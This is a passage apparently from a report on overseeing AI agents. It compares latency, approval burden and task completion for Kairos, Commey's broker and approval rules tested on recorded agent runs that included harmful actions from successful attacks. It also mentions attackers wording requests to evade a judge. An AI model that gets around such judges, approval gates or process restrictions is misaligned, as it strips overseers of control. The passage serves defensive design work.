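The software adds little delay. Kairos adds about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each network request, although its judge increases language-model token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs. Commey's broker adds about four milliseconds to a simple request. But waiting for a person to approve or refuse an action can take hours. The agent can continue with a stand-in reply during that time, but if the person refuses the action, the work based on that reply may be wasted.

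Review requests add up quickly. Commey's system asked for approval 8 times in 46 ordinary operations. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs. One rule was based on how hard each action was to reverse, and it also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data. This rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, and it would have covered all 29 harmful actions that they could identify in successful attacks. A rule limited to the most severe actions would have cut the approval requests to 1,087 but covered only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

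Because frequent prompts wear reviewers down, Silverlock reserves approval for exceptional decisions and relies on narrow permissions for the rest.

Commey's system makes some work impossible. It completed 43 of the 46 operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. One failure was a build that needed to start another program, which the system forbids so that nothing the agent started can keep running unobserved. Many build tools routinely start other programs, so a company that wants its assistant to build software would have to relax the restriction and find another way to contain those programs.

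The company could hold every email to an outsider until a person has read it, but the assistant would then save little time on correspondence. Holding only emails about money would mean fewer reviews, but a judge would first have to recognise those emails, and a forger would try to word a request so that it did not seem to be about money.
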